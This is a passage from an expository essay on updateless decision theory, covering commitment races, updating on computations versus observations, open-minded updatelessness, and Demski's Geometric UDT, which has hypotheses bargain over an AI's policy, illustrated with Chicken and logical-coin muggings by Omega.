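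Another reader suggested deterring the driver who commits first. Suppose two cooperative drivers would toss a coin to decide who gives way, and each would lose 0.5 on average. If one driver commits to holding course, the other can hold course too with probability x, so that the first driver loses 10x on average. Any x above 5% makes the coin toss the better choice for a driver who anticipates this response. Soto objected that the other driver may have a different idea of what is fair, and may commit to punishing anyone who enforces yours. The deterrent works only if the two agents' starting beliefs about bargaining are similar enough.

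### Updating on computations but not on observations

A commenter on Soto's post proposed a compromise in which the agent updates on the results of its own computations but stays updateless about what it observes. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking, so commitment races should end reasonably. It would still cooperate in the more common problems involving predictors.

The commitment prior would no longer have to include uncertainty about mathematics. The agent could use its best current probabilities for mathematics, such as the latest prices of a logical inductor, and keep a fixed prior only for the physical world. It would still pay Omega when the coin is physical.

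It gives up the average gain of $45 from a mugging with a logical coin. The commenter accepted this loss, expecting such muggings to be rare. An agent that foresaw one could also build a successor that pays. But this is the instability that led to updatelessness about mathematics. Soto added that the agent would have to make the commitment before it had thought much about the consequences.

Soto also doubted that the line between computation and observation is sharp, citing the philosopher W. V. Quine. The commenter thought it was clear enough, since whatever arrives through the agent's input channel is an observation and whatever the agent works out internally is a computation. On this definition, an agent that computes the digit itself will refuse to pay, but one that can't compute it and reads it from a calculator's display will treat it as an observation and pay.

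Soto thought pure muggings would be rare too, but expected bargaining to produce situations with the same structure. Other agents might gain by staying updateless about mathematics, and an agent that updated on its computations would be at a disadvantage against them.

### Revising the prior

*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) lets the agent revise its prior when it thinks of a possibility it had not considered. The agent asks what probabilities it should have had at the start, given the possibilities it can now conceive of. It then follows whichever policy looks best by those probabilities and is consistent with what it has already done.

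They illustrate this with a version of Chicken in which the other driver predicts Alice perfectly and moves first. If Alice's policy is to hold course whatever happens, the predictor gives way and she loses nothing. But in a modified version, the other driver has probability p of being a crazy type who never gives way. Alice now loses 10p on average if her policy is to hold course and 1 if it is to give way, so she should give way if p is above 1/10.

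Alice adopts her policy without having thought of crazy drivers, then sees the other car hold its course. A closed-minded Alice ignores the new possibility and risks a crash. An open-minded Alice asks what probability she should have given crazy drivers from the start. If her answer is 1/2, she would lose 5 on average by holding course, so she gives way.

A normal predictor can exploit this. It foresees that holding course will make Alice think of crazy drivers and give way, so it holds course and she loses 1 instead of nothing. Macé and colleagues also define an agent that refuses to revise whenever revising would make it exploitable. They think this agent, which crashes if the other driver really is crazy, puts too much weight on avoiding exploitation.

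Revision therefore brings back some of the instability. An agent that expects to revise its prior may want to bind itself first. Macé and colleagues think the agent would need at least one of three reasons to do so: staying open-minded takes more computing, open-mindedness could lead to beliefs the agent doesn't now endorse, or others respond better to an agent with a fixed policy. The last reason applies in Chicken. The instability is narrower than with ordinary updating, because the agent already knew that D might be true. Learning that D is true introduces no new possibility, so the agent still pays Omega.

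What counts as a reason to revise beliefs about mathematics is less clear, and Macé and colleagues leave that question for later work. One of the people behind the idea, commenting on Demski's essay, said that reflection on how to set priors could also justify a revision. Learning how rare primes are might then count as finding a better way to set the prior, and the agent would stop losing money on composite numbers. But giving every computed digit its computed value also sounds like a good way to set a prior, and an agent that did this would never pay over a digit it had computed.

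Demski offers a partial answer. He would call a coin fair if it belongs naturally to a sequence of coins that land heads about half the time, with no other pattern he could exploit with his limited intelligence. By this standard, D gets probability 1/2 if the digit is hard to compute, and "N is composite" gets about 0.996. Frequency-matching methods such as logical induction aim for the same values. But it is unclear which sequence is the natural one, because once the agent has computed the digit, D also belongs to the sequence of sentences it has proved, all of which are true.

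Demski also argues that people building an AI would want it to revise its prior, because they can't write down their own prior exactly. If they had narrowed it down to two candidates, they would want the AI to find out which was right and use that one. A reader objected that an updateless AI could already do this by adopting a policy that depends on what it finds. Demski's answer led to a more concrete proposal.

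### Bargaining between hypotheses

In *Geometric UDT* (2025), Demski imagines an AI that gives equal probability to two hypotheses about what people value. In rainbow-world, people value rainbows, and filling a world with them is worth 100. In puppy-world, people value puppies, and filling a world with them is worth 90. If people care only about their own world, the best policy is to find out which world the AI is in and make what people value there, for an average of 95. But if they care equally about what the AI would have done in the other world, always making rainbows is worth 200 in rainbow-world and nothing in puppy-world, for an average of 100, while making what people value in each world still averages 95. An updateless AI would then make rainbows even with overwhelming evidence that people value puppies.

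Demski's remedy is to have the hypotheses bargain. The fallback is whatever an updating agent would do. Among policies that leave no hypothesis worse off than the fallback, the agent chooses the one that maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains,

Π (E[u | Hᵢ, policy] − E[u | Hᵢ, fallback]).

In the example, the fallback is worth 100 if the rainbow hypothesis is true and 90 if the puppy hypothesis is true. Always making rainbows would be worth nothing if the puppy hypothesis is true, so the agent rejects it. One reader thought the agent should make rainbows anyway, since on either hypothesis people don't care which world they are in. Demski replied that people have true values they can't yet state precisely, and that his method serves those values better, whichever they are.

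With Omega, the method's advice depends on how the designers divide the prior into hypotheses. If "D is true" and "D is false" are separate hypotheses, paying costs $10 under the first and brings no gain under it, so the agent refuses. If a single hypothesis covers both outcomes, paying gains $45 on average under it, so the agent pays. Lizard World also remains a problem, because the fallback is to act as an updating agent, which the lizards reward. Paying Omega would therefore reduce the expected payoff under the lizard hypothesis, unless something available under the Earth hypothesis made up for the loss.

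The result also depends on the choice of fallback. In his 2024 essay, Demski considered an agent with $500 whom Omega approaches up to five times about the same coin, asking for $100 against a prize of $10,000 each time. He set the fallback at $0 on either outcome and multiplied the agent's final wealth on the two outcomes. Paying twice gives 20,500 × 300 = 6.15 million, paying three times gives 6.1 million, and never paying gives 250,000, so an agent that bargains this way pays twice and then stops. If the fallback were to refuse and keep the $500, paying would always leave the agent below the fallback on the losing outcome, and it would never pay.

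Demski acknowledges that the method also fails when two hypotheses assign exactly opposite values to outcomes. No policy can then produce a gain under both, so the product of the gains can't exceed zero. A very broad prior may contain an opposite for every hypothesis, in which case the method can't improve on its fallback, ordinary updating. Demski suggests requiring gains only under a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, chosen so that it very probably includes human values.

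### Whether logic itself is the wrong base

A participant in another online discussion of updateless choice preferred to do without probabilities. The agent would have only a utility function over combined outcomes, and would directly compare "lose $10 if D is true and gain $100 if it is false" with "nothing either way". Another participant doubted that this made much difference. The usual argument for having weights, whether we call them probabilities or degrees of caring, is that an agent should never pass up a policy that is better in some worlds and worse in none. It is unclear whether this argument works when the "worlds" differ over mathematical sentences that may refer to the agent.

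The first participant also suggested that first-order logic may have to be abandoned. A theory such as PA already "learns", because every later proof can rely on any sentence it has already proved. Building updateless reasoning on such a theory might then be as futile as building it on probabilities that change with the evidence. The participant called the idea very vague and had no replacement in mind.

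The suggestion fits priors that are coherent over PA, because PA alone settles the digit. It has less force against a prior over a theorem prover's announcements, because in that case PA determines only what the agent will observe, and the prior itself can use a weaker logic that leaves D open.
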